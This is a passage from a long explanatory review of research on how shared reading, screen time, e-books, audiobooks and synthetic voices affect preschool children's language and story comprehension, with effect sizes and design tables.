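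An experiment by the same group that did the brain scans comes closer to showing cause. In *Neuroplasticity associated with changes in conversational turn-taking following a family-based intervention*, Romeo, Leonard and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned the families of 52 children, most of them on lower incomes, to a nine-week programme on parent-child communication or to a control group with no contact. Conversational turns increased more in the families who completed the programme. Children whose turns increased more also improved more in language, and the increase in turns statistically accounted for the programme's effect on language scores.

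The programme taught many communication practices, so turn-taking may have risen alongside whatever helped the children. Only 39 children had home recordings, and the main analysis left out three whose families never attended a session. Several parent-coaching trials that Romeo and colleagues review had similar results. Caregivers who received personal feedback talked more with their children, and some reported that the children's vocabularies had grown. But parents who know they were coached may be more likely to notice new words.

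Turn counts can mislead when used to judge a device, because the recorder's software counts turns by timing, regardless of meaning. If a scripted agent answers a child's remark about a hungry bird with "Good try! Look at the river", the exchange still counts as a turn. A company could therefore report hundreds of turns per child even if its agent never responded to what a child meant.

### What the reply contains

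Explanatory feedback tells a child why her answer was right or wrong. If she says Bear took his boot off, "Good job!" doesn't correct her mistake, but "It fell off when he slipped, look, it's in the river" corrects it and shows her the evidence. Expansion instead improves the form of her answer. Both should help most when her answer is partly right, which is more common with why-questions than with naming questions.

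Researchers have mainly tested feedback and expansion as parts of dialogic reading, so neither has its own effect size. Parents often expand without training. In *Home-literacy environments and language development in toddlers with Down syndrome*, all 12 observed mothers expanded on the text or commented on the pictures, but only two asked complex questions. Training probably changes how often parents ask complex questions more than how often they expand.

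Adults' replies can be affiliative, as when they mirror a feeling or encourage the child, or informative, as when they name something or correct the child. *Do young children learn better from an informative or affiliative virtual agent?*, a project description from the École normale supérieure in Paris, proposes to compare the two in software. The answer matters for toy design because encouragement is easy to write in advance, whereas a good correction depends on what the child said.

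Following the child's questions should help for the same reason other contingent responses do. A girl who asks what herons eat has chosen a topic she cares about and shown what she doesn't know. There is little direct evidence, partly because the behaviour is uncommon. In the 40 families that Anderson and colleagues observed, parents and children together asked few questions.

### Pointing, the child's own life and warmth

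When an adult points at a picture or looks at it, the child can tell which of several things a new word refers to. Toddlers in the modi experiment relied on the speaker's gaze, which was their only clue. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that gaze also helped the babies in the live Mandarin sessions, who followed the speaker's eyes to the books and toys. In another experiment with the modi task, more children learned the word from video when a parent pointed out that the objects on the television were the same as those in the room. The evidence for shared attention is experimental, but it comes from toddlers learning single words in a laboratory.

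Linking the story to the child's life gives her a reason to care about a word and something familiar to connect it with. Troseth and colleagues describe an experiment that tested relevance on its own, outside reading. Preschoolers learned the name of a new toy when the experimenter said it came from a shop downtown and was for local children, but not when she said it came from a faraway country and was special to the children there. It is a reasonable guess that asking "Remember when you left your glove on the bus?" does the same for the word "lost". Only seven of the 12 mothers of toddlers with Down syndrome made such links while reading.

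Warmth has the weakest evidence, mainly because it is hard to vary in an experiment, as researchers would not randomly assign parents to read coldly for weeks. *Shared storybook reading with children at family risk of dyslexia* lists the emotional quality of the session among the features that earlier studies linked to good outcomes. Conversation may explain some of this link. *Shaping linguistic input in parent‐infant interactions* cites research in which babies of very anxious mothers took fewer conversational turns with them and had smaller vocabularies. The main benefit of warmth may be that it makes a child want to read again the next day, which a test at the end of one session can't detect.

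### Why questions help with the book but not always with language

In Blewitt's research, children learned more of a book's words when adults asked questions about those words. Questions from software can also improve story comprehension, and Xu and colleagues traced part of that benefit to extra talk about the story. Yet in Noble and colleagues' meta-analysis, programmes that used dialogic techniques did not have significantly larger effects on language than those that didn't.

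A general vocabulary test contains very few of a book's words, so children can learn those words and score only slightly higher. Suppose a programme teaches 40 words, and the test has 100 items drawn evenly from the 10,000 words a child might know. The test will include an average of 0.4 taught words. If the standard deviation is 10 items, a child who learned all 40 words would gain an average of 0.04 standard deviations. She would have to learn 200 words to gain 0.2.

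The same gap appears in studies of vocabulary teaching and reading comprehension that Marulis and Neuman summarise. An early review found an effect size of 0.97 on understanding passages that contained the taught words, and 0.30 on general comprehension. A later, stricter review found 0.50 on researcher-written tests and 0.10 on standardised tests. These reviews also cover older children, but the pattern fits what the arithmetic predicts.

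If children forget within days most of the words they learn from a book, a test given a week after a programme ends will detect much less learning than a test given on the same afternoon as the reading.

Questions may also improve skills that vocabulary tests don't capture. In Blewitt's second experiment, the order of the questions affected how well children defined words but not how well they recognised or named things, so a test that asks a child to point to one of four pictures would have missed the effect. Xing and colleagues found an improvement in storytelling, which fits the same explanation.

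Dialogic reading may differ little in practice from ordinary shared reading. Trained adults may ask more questions but mostly easy ones, as the teachers in Deshmukh's study did, and parents in the comparison groups may already use some of the same techniques. The 2020 trial by Noble and colleagues is evidence against part of this, because the parents learned the techniques but their children gained no more than the others.

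Finally, the meta-analysis could have missed a real difference, because the studies that used dialogic techniques also differed from those that didn't in the children's ages, the tests and the comparison groups. The non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that technique makes no difference, though technique may still add very little to general language over a few weeks.

Mismatched tests and forgotten words probably explain most of the puzzle, since both are well documented and would occur even if questions worked perfectly. If so, a device that asks good questions should improve a child's understanding of the story being read fairly quickly. Improving the child's general language would take hundreds of words, repeated over months.

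### Which behaviours a device could perform

A device can follow a script very consistently, such as by defining a word or asking a harder question on the third reading. Behaviours that depend on the child are harder because the software must first recognise what she said or detect where she is looking. According to *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning*, the on-screen faces used in infant research almost never adapt to a baby's gaze, smiles or babbling. Most narrators in children's apps are also recordings. The last three columns of the table show what the hardware allows, though a particular product may not do it.

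| Behaviour | Evidence that it helps | Voice-only device | Screen | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions, easy then hard | Two small experiments on a book's words (Blewitt and colleagues); the order mattered for definitions only | Yes | Yes, and the child can answer by tapping | Yes |
| Feedback that explains | Mostly tested as part of dialogic reading | Yes, if it recognises the answer | Yes, and it can show the evidence in the picture | Yes, if it recognises the answer |
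| Expanding the child's words | Mostly tested as part of dialogic reading | With a language model; a script covers only expected answers | Same as voice-only | Same as voice-only |
| Repeating and defining words | Strong for the taught words (Marulis and Neuman), much weaker for general vocabulary | Yes | Yes, with pictures | Yes |
| Contingent response | Experiments with babies and toddlers, all with human partners; mixed results over video; correlations for older children | In part, through speech | In part, through speech and taps | In part, through speech and movement |
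| Pointing and shared attention | Experiments with toddlers learning single words | No, though it can say where to look | It can highlight a picture, but needs a camera to follow the child's gaze | It can turn or point if it has moving parts, and needs a camera to follow gaze |
| Linking the story to the child's life | One experiment on relevance, outside reading | General questions only, unless it stores facts about the child | Same as voice-only | Same as voice-only |
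| Following the child's own questions | Indirect, from work on contingent response | With a language model | With a language model | With a language model |
| Warmth | Correlations only | Tone of voice | Tone and an animated face | Tone, a face and something to hug |

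## What children lose when device time replaces reading with an adult

An app could read a picture book aloud, define unfamiliar words and ask good questions about the story, and a child could still end up worse off if her father would otherwise have read to her that evening. Displacement happens when device use takes time that would have gone to another activity. A reading device can displace a parent's reading, television, or time when nobody would have read to the child. The same 15 minutes with an app could therefore set back a child whose parent would have read to her, but help a child who would have been watching television.

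### Keeping a log of the minutes

Parents can find out what a device displaces by writing down how the child spends her evenings for a week before it arrives, and again a month or so later, when the novelty has worn off.

Suppose the girl's father used to read to her for 15 minutes on five evenings a week (75 minutes), and she watched 240 minutes of television a week. A month after the app arrives, she uses it for 15 minutes every evening (105 minutes a week), her father reads to her on two evenings (30 minutes), and she watches 200 minutes of television. So 45 of the app's 105 minutes replaced her father's reading, 40 replaced television, and the other 20 replaced time when she was playing alone or waiting for dinner.

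Whether she gains depends on how much the app helps her language compared with her father's reading. If a minute with the app helps half as much as a minute of his reading, and television and waiting don't help at all, the app's 105 minutes are worth 52.5 minutes of his reading. They replace 45 minutes of it, so she comes out slightly ahead. If the app is only 40% as good as his reading, its 105 minutes are worth 42 and she loses. Under these assumptions, a device helps only if its value per minute, as a fraction of the parent's reading, is larger than the share of its time that came from that reading (here 45 of 105 minutes, or 43%).

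Parents can measure at home what share of an app's time replaces reading with an adult, but they would need a controlled comparison to know what fraction of the benefit of adult reading the app provides. In a family that already reads every night, nearly all of the app's bedtime minutes may replace reading with a parent, so the app would have to be about as good as the parent for the child not to lose out. The comparison should be with the reading that would otherwise have happened, though, and a tired father who rushes through the book probably sets a lower standard than the trained parents in trials.

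### Swapping fifteen minutes on paper

Researchers estimate such trade-offs with an isotemporal substitution model, which epidemiologists developed to study physical activity. It is a form of regression, a method that estimates how a score changes with each of several things while the others stay the same. Suppose a child's score depends on her daily minutes of reading with an adult (R), screen use (S) and everything else (O), and that each minute of these is worth r, s and o points:

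score = a + rR + sS + oO

The total time, T, is R + S + O, so S equals T − R − O. Substituting this for S gives:

score = a + (r − s)R + (o − s)O + sT

The model no longer has a separate term for screen time. If total time and everything else stay fixed, an extra minute of reading must replace a minute of screen time, so the coefficient on reading, r − s, is the predicted change from that swap. If reading adds 0.05 points a minute and screens subtract 0.01, the coefficient is 0.06, and the predicted gain from a 15-minute swap is 0.9 points. The coefficient would also be 0.06 if reading added nothing and screens subtracted 0.06, so it can't show on its own whether reading helps or screens harm.

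The model also assumes that every minute has the same effect, whether it is the first of the day or the sixtieth. The researchers compare children who already divide their days differently, and do not have any child swap one activity for another.

Li, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Screens or books?*, applied the model to 202 kindergarten children aged three to six in Lanzhou, China. Parents reported how long their children spent playing with them, reading with them and using screens. They reported screen time separately for educational and recreational content, and for viewing alone and with a parent. According to Petrova (2026), in *Swapping screen time for books boosts language skills in preschoolers*, moving time from screens to parent-child reading predicted better language and emotional skills, and moving time from reading to screens predicted worse ones. Replacing reading with educational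 screen time or with screen time shared with a parent also predicted lower scores.

The language tests measured children's awareness of the sounds in words and the visual patterns of written characters, and how quickly they named familiar objects. These skills are closer to early reading than to vocabulary or grammar, so the results are only indirect evidence about general language skill.

Petrova reports the direction of these swaps but not their size. Chang, Zhu and Wang (2024), in *An isochronic substitution benefit study of the effects of screen time*, report coefficients from the same kind of model for 583 children aged three to six at seven kindergartens in Changsha. Scores on their language test had a standard deviation of 14.7 points. They give the change for 10 minutes a day, so the table shows their figures multiplied by 1.5 to give the change for 15 minutes.

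| 15 minutes a day moved from | To | Predicted change in language score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television for entertainment | Learning alone without a screen, such as reading or drawing | +0.8 | 0.1 to 1.6 |
| Television for entertainment | Learning on a phone, tablet or similar device | +0.8 | −0.2 to 1.9 |
| Television for entertainment | Learning with parents, such as bedtime stories | 0.0 | −1.0 to 1.0 |
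| Learning with parents | Learning on a phone, tablet or similar device | +0.8 | −0.6 to 2.2 |

A gain of 0.8 points is about 0.06 standard deviations. If the relationship were a straight line, a child would have to switch nearly an hour a day from devices to reading to gain 0.2 standard deviations, the bottom of the benchmark range for a trained adult.

The last row of the table contradicts Li and colleagues, because it predicts that a child gains when device time replaces time with her parents. Its interval is wide enough to include a loss, but there was also no sign of the expected benefit from bedtime stories. Chang and colleagues suggest that local kindergartens encouraged children to learn independently, and that some parents spent poor-quality time with their children. Parents may also sit down more with a child who is struggling. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their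 own surprising finding that replacing reading with parent-child play predicted lower awareness of written characters.

Li and colleagues measured shared reading separately rather than within the broader category of "learning with parents", so their study is the better guide to what happens when a device replaces a story. But it is a single study of 202 children, and the evidence that children lose language when this happens is more limited than headlines suggest.

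### When the device takes over from a parent

*Longitudinal Associations Between Screen Use and Reading in Preschool-Aged Children* (2021), by McArthur, Browne and colleagues, examined whether screens displace reading among 2,440 mothers and children in Calgary, Canada. Mothers reported screen use and reading when the children were two, three and five. The model distinguished between changes relative to each child's usual level and lasting differences between families, such as long-term stress. Those lasting differences could otherwise make screen use and reading appear to influence each other.

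Children who used screens more than usual for them at two read less than usual at three (coefficient −0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to −0.02). Those who read less than usual at three used screens more at five (−0.11, from −0.19 to −0.02). Ten minutes less reading a day at three went with about 25 more minutes of screens a week at five, which is small compared with the five-year-olds' average of 11 hours a week.

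The study found no significant effect of reading at two on screen use at three, and concludes that screen use came first. But its reading measure could hardly have detected such an effect. At age two, parents were asked how often an adult read to the child, and the average answer was 3.92 on a scale where 4 meant daily, which left little variation to predict later screen use. The question also changed at each age, and at five it asked how long the child read or looked at books, which a child might do alone. Screen use at three did not predict reading at five either. The study is fair evidence that screens displace a little reading in toddlerhood, but weak evidence about how much a reading device would displace at four.

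### When nobody would have read

A device looks most attractive when no one would otherwise be reading to the child. That time may be growing, as Heubeck (2026) reports in *Parents Are Reading Less to Preschool-Age Kids at Home. What’s to Blame?*, but the child may still be talking with someone during it. If she would have spent 20 minutes in the kitchen asking her father what was for dinner, she loses that conversation when she uses an app instead.

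Home recordings give some idea of what children lose. *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk* (Brushe, Melhuish and Reilly, 2024) followed 220 Australian families. Every six months from age one to three, the child wore a recorder at home for a 16-hour day. Software counted the talk, as in the study by Romeo and colleagues, and researchers listened to the segments with electronic noise to tell screens from microwaves and music. The method doesn't rely on parents remembering how much the television was on.

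At age three, each additional minute of screen time was associated with 6.6 fewer adult words, 4.9 fewer child vocalisations and 1.1 fewer conversational turns. Three-year-olds in the study averaged just under three hours of screen time a day. Telethon Kids Institute, where Brushe worked, estimates that this could mean 194 missed turns daily. The recorder also picked up screens that only the parent was using, so part of the loss could come from adults looking at their own phones.

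Solitary use is a further concern, because a parent who buys a device to fill an empty half-hour will probably leave the room. *Solitary Screen Time Exacerbates Later Socioemotional Problems in Young Children* (Selover, Leggett-James et al., 2026) followed 546 Danish children aged four and five over a school year. Teachers tested the children's vocabulary and rated their communication skills and behaviour, and parents reported how much time the children spent alone with screens. Children with small vocabularies developed more conduct problems by the spring, but only if they also spent a lot of time alone with screens. According to the university's press release, *FAU Study* (Galoustian, 2026), that meant an average of at least 10 to 30 minutes a day. Brett Laursen, the senior author, attributes the result to children missing practice in conversation and compromise while they are alone with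 a device.

That is a plausible account of the behaviour, but the study is often a poor fit for claims about language. Solitary screen time had almost no correlation with vocabulary (0.04), and the researchers did not test whether language improved or worsened over the year. They collected the data in 2012 and 2013, asked only two survey questions about screens, and filled in nearly a third of the parents' reports statistically. *Screen Time of Preschool-Aged Children and Their Mothers, and Children's Language Development* (Mustonen, Torppa and Stolt, 2022), a Finnish study of 164 younger children, aged two and a half to four, did find a link with language. More time alone with screens went with weaker vocabulary and general language, after allowing for age, birth order and the mother's education. The mother's own screen time showed the same pattern.

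A half-hour is easiest for a device to improve on when the child would otherwise have little conversation. A child playing next to a talkative grandmother has much more to lose from device time than one sitting in a car behind a silent driver.

### When it takes over from television

Children usually lose less when device time replaces television, because adults already talk to them less while it is on. In a 2009 study that Brushe and colleagues describe, adults spoke 770 fewer words to their children for every hour of audible television. A child who spent that hour on a reading app instead would lose little conversation, and the app might at least include questions for her to answer. Chang and colleagues also predict a language gain from moving television time to learning on another device, though the gain could be zero.

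The effect of replacing television with an app also depends on what the child was watching. An app has to be better to improve on *Sesame Street* than to improve on cartoons chosen by an autoplay algorithm. *Is all screen time bad for children?* (Carl, 2026) describes a University of Georgia review of 30 studies, which concluded that content, the child's age and whether a parent watches along can all shape the effect of screens. A child who watches programmes and talks about them with family could lose those conversations if given a tablet and headphones instead.

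Parents tend to hope that the app will replace television, but it may not. The television can stay on for the rest of the family while the girl uses the app, and the log would then show that her time on the app came from another activity.

### What else could explain the pattern

All of these studies are observational, so they have the same weakness as the correlations between home reading and language. *Bridging the gap* reports that more educated parents read to their preschoolers more and have children who use screens less. If these children also know more words because their parents use more words at dinner, the substitution model would attribute some of that difference to more reading and some to less screen use, making r − s too large. *Associations Between Early Screen Exposure and Neurocognitive Outcomes in Children*, a review of children aged two to five, found that some links between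 screens and language weakened or lost significance once researchers adjusted for factors such as parents' education and the home literacy environment. *Dense connectivity in networks of red-flag language milestones among high screen-time children* found that children with little screen time were also read to more often, and that reading had the largest estimated effect of the variables examined.

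A child's language skills can also affect how much screen time she gets. Research covered by Dolan (2026), in *Screen time and cognitive skills often predict each other over time*, suggests that media habits and cognitive skills often predict each other, with patterns that vary by child. The research also looked at parents who use screens to calm an upset child. A girl who can't yet say what she wants may be upset more often and so get the tablet more often.

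The researchers adjusted for some of this. Chang and colleagues adjusted for age and socioeconomic status, Brushe and colleagues for the mother's education and distress among other things, and McArthur and colleagues for anything about a family that stays constant. None could rule out the effects of changes such as a new baby, which might cut reading and raise screen use in the same month. On balance, these biases probably exaggerate the harm of swapping reading for screens. Careless reporting of minutes tends to weaken real associations, and nobody knows how far these errors offset each other.

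### Devices that answer back

Almost none of this evidence concerns conversation with a device. The Danish data date from 2012 and 2013, the Calgary children were born around 2009 to 2011, and the Australian recordings ended in 2021. Li and colleagues split screen time into educational and recreational, so a game about letters and an agent that discusses herons could fall into the same category. Time with a smart speaker or a talking bear that has no display might not count as screen time.

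The software that processes the home recordings might classify replies from a toy's conversational agent as electronic noise, or mistake them for an adult's speech and count them as conversational turns. In either case, the recordings would not measure how good the replies were.

The time arithmetic also applies to an agent, but the value of its minutes, s in the equation, has to be estimated separately. That value could be higher than for ordinary screen time because the agent responds to what the child says. But if children enjoy the agent more, it may also take up more of the evening and displace more.

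In January 2026, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the US professional body for paediatricians, published a policy statement on children and media. *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents* (Munzer, Parga-Belinkie and Milkovich, 2026) argues that focusing on screen limits and children's own behaviour is too narrow. According to *AAP Guidance on Kids and Today's Digital Ecosystem* (Gallagher, 2026), the statement counts interactive assistants as digital media, alongside television and games, and no longer treats all of this as "screen time" that is up to families to control. In announcing the statement, the American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) said that companies design most platforms to increase engagement and profit, not to support children's health and development.

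This is sensible for a talking toy, which a limit on screen minutes would not cover, but it gives a parent less help in choosing between an app and a book at bedtime. Munzer was more specific in Education Week (2026), explaining that infants and toddlers struggle to transfer what they see on a flat screen to the world around them, while a caregiver reading a book about zoo animals can remind the child of her own visit to the zoo. An agent could also mention the visit if somebody had told it, but a father who was there already knows about it.

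## E-books and recorded narration

Whether an app is a good replacement for shared reading depends on how much a child learns from each. Researchers have directly compared shared reading with devices that read aloud but do not converse many times. These devices include e-books with recorded narration, audiobook players and smart speakers that only narrate. They cannot respond to what a child says, so any advantage has to come from the pictures, the sound, the things the child can tap, or an adult who sits with the child.

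### The same story on paper and on a screen

*A Comparison of Children's Reading on Paper Versus Screen* (Furenes, Kucirkova and Bus, 2021) pooled 39 studies with 1,812 children aged one to eight, most of them four or five. Every study compared digital and paper versions of the same story. Researchers then tested children's comprehension, for example by asking them to retell the story, or their knowledge of words from the book.

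Across 26 studies, children's comprehension was almost the same with e-books and paper books (g = −0.07, 95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.04; negative values favour paper). But that average combines e-books that add only narration with e-books that have many things to tap, and the two kinds gave different results.

| Digital version, compared with paper | Test | Studies | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
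|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded voice or highlighted text only | Comprehension | 10 | −0.22 | −0.36 to −0.08 |
| Story-related features, no dictionary | Comprehension | 8 | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.32 |
| Dictionary only | Comprehension | 5 | −0.05 | −0.32 to 0.23 |
| Dictionary and story-related features | Comprehension | 3 | −0.20 | −0.40 to 0.01 |
| E-book without adult help, against paper with it | Comprehension | 7 | −0.22 | −0.38 to −0.06 |
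| All e-books | Book's words | 18 | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| Dictionary only | Book's words | 4 | 0.49 | 0.23 to 0.74 |
| Dictionary and story-related features | Book's words | 6 | 0.09 | −0.11 to 0.28 |

In ten studies, children understood a plain e-book less well than the same book on paper. The effect size of −0.22 puts the average child with the e-book at about the 41st percentile of children with the paper version. Adults gave the same help with both versions, or none with either, so the absence of an adult can't explain the gap. Furenes and colleagues suggest that tapping and swiping take up attention the story needs, and that children who are used to games keep looking for something to tap.

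The American Educational Research Association's press release *Analysis Finds that Digital Picture Books Harm Young Children's Learning* (2021) reports that children were less likely overall to understand digital picture books than print ones. The paper it summarizes supports this claim for plain e-books but not for e-books in general.

A study funded by Amazon had a more favorable result. According to Campus Technology's *Study Finds Story Comprehension for Digital and Print Books Similar* (2017), 38 children aged three and four understood stories "equally well" in either format. Furenes and colleagues included this study and calculated effects of 0.04 for recalling the story and −0.18 for putting its events in order. The study had too few children to distinguish no difference from a deficit of 0.22.

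Children did clearly better with paper books in schools (−0.28), where groups often share one screen, but not in homes (0.08) or laboratories (0.06). They also did better with paper in samples that included low-income families (−0.19). The figure for homes comes from only five studies, so it offers parents little reassurance. In many of the 39 studies, the person testing the children knew which version they had used.

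### Animation, hotspots and games

Story-related features add information about the plot. In one e-book, Elmo goes to the doctor, and a child can tap each character in the waiting room to find out why that character is there. E-books with features like this and no dictionary did better than paper by 0.17, but this result is fragile. Furenes and colleagues removed three studies as outliers, and in two of them children understood an e-book with story-related features much less well than the paper version (−0.88 and −0.93). Both studies were small, but the confidence interval around 0.17 starts at 0.01, so including them would probably have made the advantage non-significant.

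There is better evidence for pictures that move by themselves. Takacs, Swart and Bus (2015), in *Benefits and pitfalls of multimedia and interactive features in technology-enhanced storybooks*, pooled 43 studies with 2,147 children aged 3 to 10. The studies compared stories with technological additions, on devices from televisions to tablets, with more traditional storytelling. Stories with animation, music or sound effects and nothing to tap improved comprehension by 0.39 (0.20 to 0.59) and expressive vocabulary, mostly words from the book, by 0.24. When stories also had dictionaries, games or hotspots (places in the picture that do something when tapped), the effect on comprehension was −0.14 (−0.38 to 0.11).

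When an animation shows an event as the narrator describes it, a child doesn't have to remember the sentence while searching the picture. Hotspots, which play an effect when tapped or clicked, make the child leave the story and come back to it. In an experiment by de Jong and Bus, children who could choose between listening and playing with the effects hardly listened at all. Takacs and colleagues cite a 2012 analysis of 137 popular American e-books for young children, which found hotspots in 75% of the books. Only about a fifth of the hotspots related to the story.

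The gap between 0.39 for stories without interactive features and −0.14 for stories with them probably exaggerates the harm from those features, because the two groups were compared with different alternatives. Of the 21 comparisons behind the 0.39, nine were with sound alone and seven with a still-picture version of the same story. In most of the 13 comparisons behind the −0.14, the alternative was much stronger: a parent, teacher or researcher read the paper book to the child. In one experiment in the collection, Smeets and Bus compared both kinds of story with the same still-picture e-book. Comprehension was 0.11 higher with animation alone and 0.19 higher with animation plus hotspots that explained difficult words, so the hotspots did not appear to reduce comprehension in that experiment.

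Takacs and colleagues also found no benefit from interactive features that were relevant to the story or to literacy (−0.06), whereas the later review by Furenes and colleagues found an effect of 0.17. These results may not conflict, because Takacs and colleagues counted dictionaries as relevant features and Furenes and colleagues analysed them separately. The interval around −0.06 also extends to 0.21, so it includes 0.17.

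How much an e-book feature interrupts the story may matter more than whether it is relevant. *Children's Learning From Interactive eBooks*, an experiment with preschoolers, found that simple features that directed attention to something relevant were no better for comprehension or word learning than simple irrelevant ones. Neither kind interrupted the story, and the researchers concluded that such features are not necessarily helpful or harmful.

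Designers can also direct a child's attention without asking the child to do anything. A slow zoom towards a boot in a picture, for example, partly replaces an adult pointing at it. Bus, Sarı and Takacs, in *The promise of multimedia enhancement in children's digital storybooks*, describe growing evidence that camera movements and motion added to still pictures help comprehension, particularly among easily distracted children.

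### Why a dictionary can help with words but not the story

Suppose the narrator reads "A heron watched the boot float by" and a girl taps the heron. The narration stops, a voice defines the word, and the story resumes. Hearing the word again and hearing it defined both help her learn "heron".

A child who hears a word defined partway through a story also has to remember the plot, such as that Bear's boot has fallen in the river and Bear is still on the bank. Young children can keep only a little in mind at once, so if she forgets about the boot, she may not understand two pages later why Bear has a cold foot. Furenes and colleagues explain the pattern in their results this way, and suggest that parents rarely explain hard words because they sense that it would interrupt the story.

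There is fairly good evidence that children learn words better from e-books with a dictionary and no other extras (effect size 0.49), though it comes from only four studies. The benefit mostly disappeared when the e-books also had story-related features (0.09), perhaps because those books explained fewer words.

The evidence for worse comprehension is much weaker. The −0.20 difference for e-books with both kinds of feature comes from studies in which an adult helped children with the paper book but nobody helped with the e-book, so the lack of help could explain the whole difference. When children had the same help with both versions, or none with either, they understood e-books with a dictionary about as well as paper books (0.04). A dictionary probably makes some children miss part of the plot, but no study in the review isolates that effect.

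### An adult beside the e-book

Children who heard a paper book with an adult's help understood it better, by 0.22, than children who used an enhanced e-book without help. This comparison is the closest to a parent's choice of whether to hand over the tablet at bedtime. However, the e-books were not very good. Only three of the seven had features that focused on the story, and the other four had a dictionary.

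An earlier meta-analysis by Takacs and colleagues, *Can the computer replace the adult for storybook reading?*, excluded e-books whose only added features were interactive, which made the comparison more favorable to e-books. It found no difference in comprehension between stories with multimedia features and print books that an adult helped the child understand. Good animation may therefore help a child understand one book on one day almost as well as an adult does.

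Comprehension was probably best when children had both adult support and a good e-book. Across five studies that gave the same adult support with both formats, e-books with story-related features did better than paper by 0.20 (0.03 to 0.36).

The clearest experiment on word learning is Korat and Shneor (2019), *Can e-books support low SES parental mediation to enrich children's vocabulary?*, which randomly assigned 128 kindergartners from low-income families to use e-books with or without a dictionary, and with or without their mothers. According to the thesis behind the paper, Shneor (2017), *Can E-Book Support LSES Parental Mediation for Enriching Child's Vocabulary?*, the 32 children in each group read two e-books four times each. Children who had both the dictionary and their mothers learned the most words, followed by those who had only the dictionary. Children who had only their mothers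 did about as well as the dictionary-only group at understanding the words and using them in a story. All three groups improved more than children who had neither.

The dictionary also led mothers to explain more words, including some it didn't define, and to make more connections beyond the text. It made no difference whether the dictionary gave a general definition, explained the word within the story, or did both, so a publisher could use the shortest version.

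In *Vocabulary enrichment using an E-book with and without kindergarten teacher's support*, Korat, Atishkin and Segal-Drori (2021) found similar results with 103 children and a teacher instead of a mother. The children still knew the words a month later. Both experiments tested only words from the e-books. They don't show whether the dictionary interfered with the story, or how well children would have learned the words with a mother and a paper book.

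### How a tablet changes the conversation

Even when an adult reads an e-book with a child, what the adult says may not help the child's language development. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Differences in parent-toddler interactions with electronic versus print books* (Munzer, 2019), 37 parents each read a print book, a basic e-book and an enhanced e-book with sound effects or animation with their toddlers. Researchers filmed them and coded what they said in ten-second intervals.

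| Average count or score | Print | Basic e-book | Enhanced e-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's dialogic talk, such as questions about the story | 11.9 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| Parent's talk about the format or device | 1.9 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| Toddler's talk about the book | 15.0 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| Reading together, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Parents talked almost as much with the enhanced e-book as with print (28.1 against 29.5), but more of their talk was about the tablet, such as "don't touch that button," an example from Contemporary Pediatrics. Toddlers talked less about the book with both kinds of e-book, including the one without sound effects, so some of the loss came from the tablet itself. Munzer tested a single reading app in one area and did not measure comprehension. The experiment shows that children had less conversation, but any loss of language is inferred from research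 on conversational turns.

Michigan Medicine's *Reading print books to toddlers is better than e-books* describes a later study from the same university with a similar result. The 72 parents talked more with their two-year-olds when reading print books than when using tablet apps.

Toddlers often seem happier with a tablet than with a print book. Strouse and Ganea (2017), in *Parent–Toddler Behavior and Language Differ When Reading Electronic and Print Picture Books*, randomly assigned the parents of 102 toddlers aged 17 to 26 months to read either two commercial e-books or print versions with the same content. The toddlers who were read e-books paid more attention and showed more positive emotion. That may help a lot with a child who won't sit still for a print book. But a child can watch a screen intently and say little about the story, so designers who want conversation have to build in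 support for it, as e-books that prompt the parent try to do.

### Audiobooks and synthetic voices

An audio player such as a Yoto or Toniebox plays a story when a child inserts a card or puts a small figure on top. In guidance updated in April 2026, the American Academy of Pediatrics says researchers haven't studied these players in younger children. It calls them a positive independent activity, but advises against using them to replace reading together. The closest evidence on narration is a 2018 study of four- and five-year-olds who couldn't yet read. They recalled far more of an e-book with recorded narration than without it, and they recalled the most when a parent read it to them.

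An audio player also leaves out the pictures. In the review by Takacs and colleagues, children understood animated stories better than audio alone, with an effect size of 0.43. That is a reason to give a young child the paper book to look at while she listens, though no study here tested this with preschoolers. In a study the academy describes, third and fourth graders learned more words from audiobooks when they also had short one-to-one sessions with a trained adult. Weaker readers made significant gains only with this support.

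Publishers increasingly use synthetic voices, though older research found that people learn more from a human narrator than from a machine. *Neural mechanisms of video learning influenced by pedagogical agents' image and voice* describes this as a "voice effect". But synthetic speech has improved a great deal since the early experiments.

In *Can AI-generated pedagogical agents (AIPA) replace human teacher in picture book videos?*, Bai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 80 Chinese kindergartners, aged five and a half to six and a half, to watch a video of a picture book with a teacher on screen. The teacher's voice and face were each either recorded or synthetic, which made four groups. The groups did not differ significantly in comprehension, retelling or their ratings of the video.

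Averaged over the two faces, children who heard the synthetic voice scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on comprehension, with a margin of error of about 0.44 in either direction. They also retold the story better, scoring 6.5 against 4.9. These results don't prove that the voices are equivalent, because the margin is wide and the comprehension test, which had 14 questions with two possible answers each, had low reliability (0.45). They show no sign that a good synthetic voice harms learning, at least for one story and a test straight afterwards. Both voices were recordings, so the experiment didn't test replacing a teacher who is in the room.

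Voice cloning imitates a particular person's voice, and parents might like a device that reads in theirs. *Kahaani* (2024), a storytelling system for children, includes this feature. Its evaluation had raters judge how closely the clone matched the original voice and how natural it sounded. Evidence on learning comes from adults. In *Voice Cloning Using AI vs Traditional Audio Recording for Prerecorded Courses*, a randomised trial of medical teaching, students learned about as much from a cloned voice as from a real recording, and the clone cut production time by 36%. In *Who cares about artificial intelligence?*, audiobook listeners rated AI narrators and professional actors almost the same. None of these studies tested whether children benefit from hearing a parent's cloned voice when the parent isn't there to respond.

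### Which features to keep

The choice depends on whether the aim is for a child to follow the story or to learn its words.

| Feature | Understanding the story | Learning the book's words | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded narration | Helps a child who can't read, but plain narrated e-books do worse than paper | No clear evidence on its own | Keep, with a switch so that an adult can read instead |
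| Animation and sound that match the text | 0.39 | 0.24 | Keep |
| Short explanations of the plot | 0.17, fragile | No clear gain | Keep a few, at natural pauses |
| Dictionary | About zero, with a possible cost | 0.49 | Keep for word learning, with an off switch |
| Text visible on the screen | No clear evidence | 0.25 for e-books that show it | Keep |
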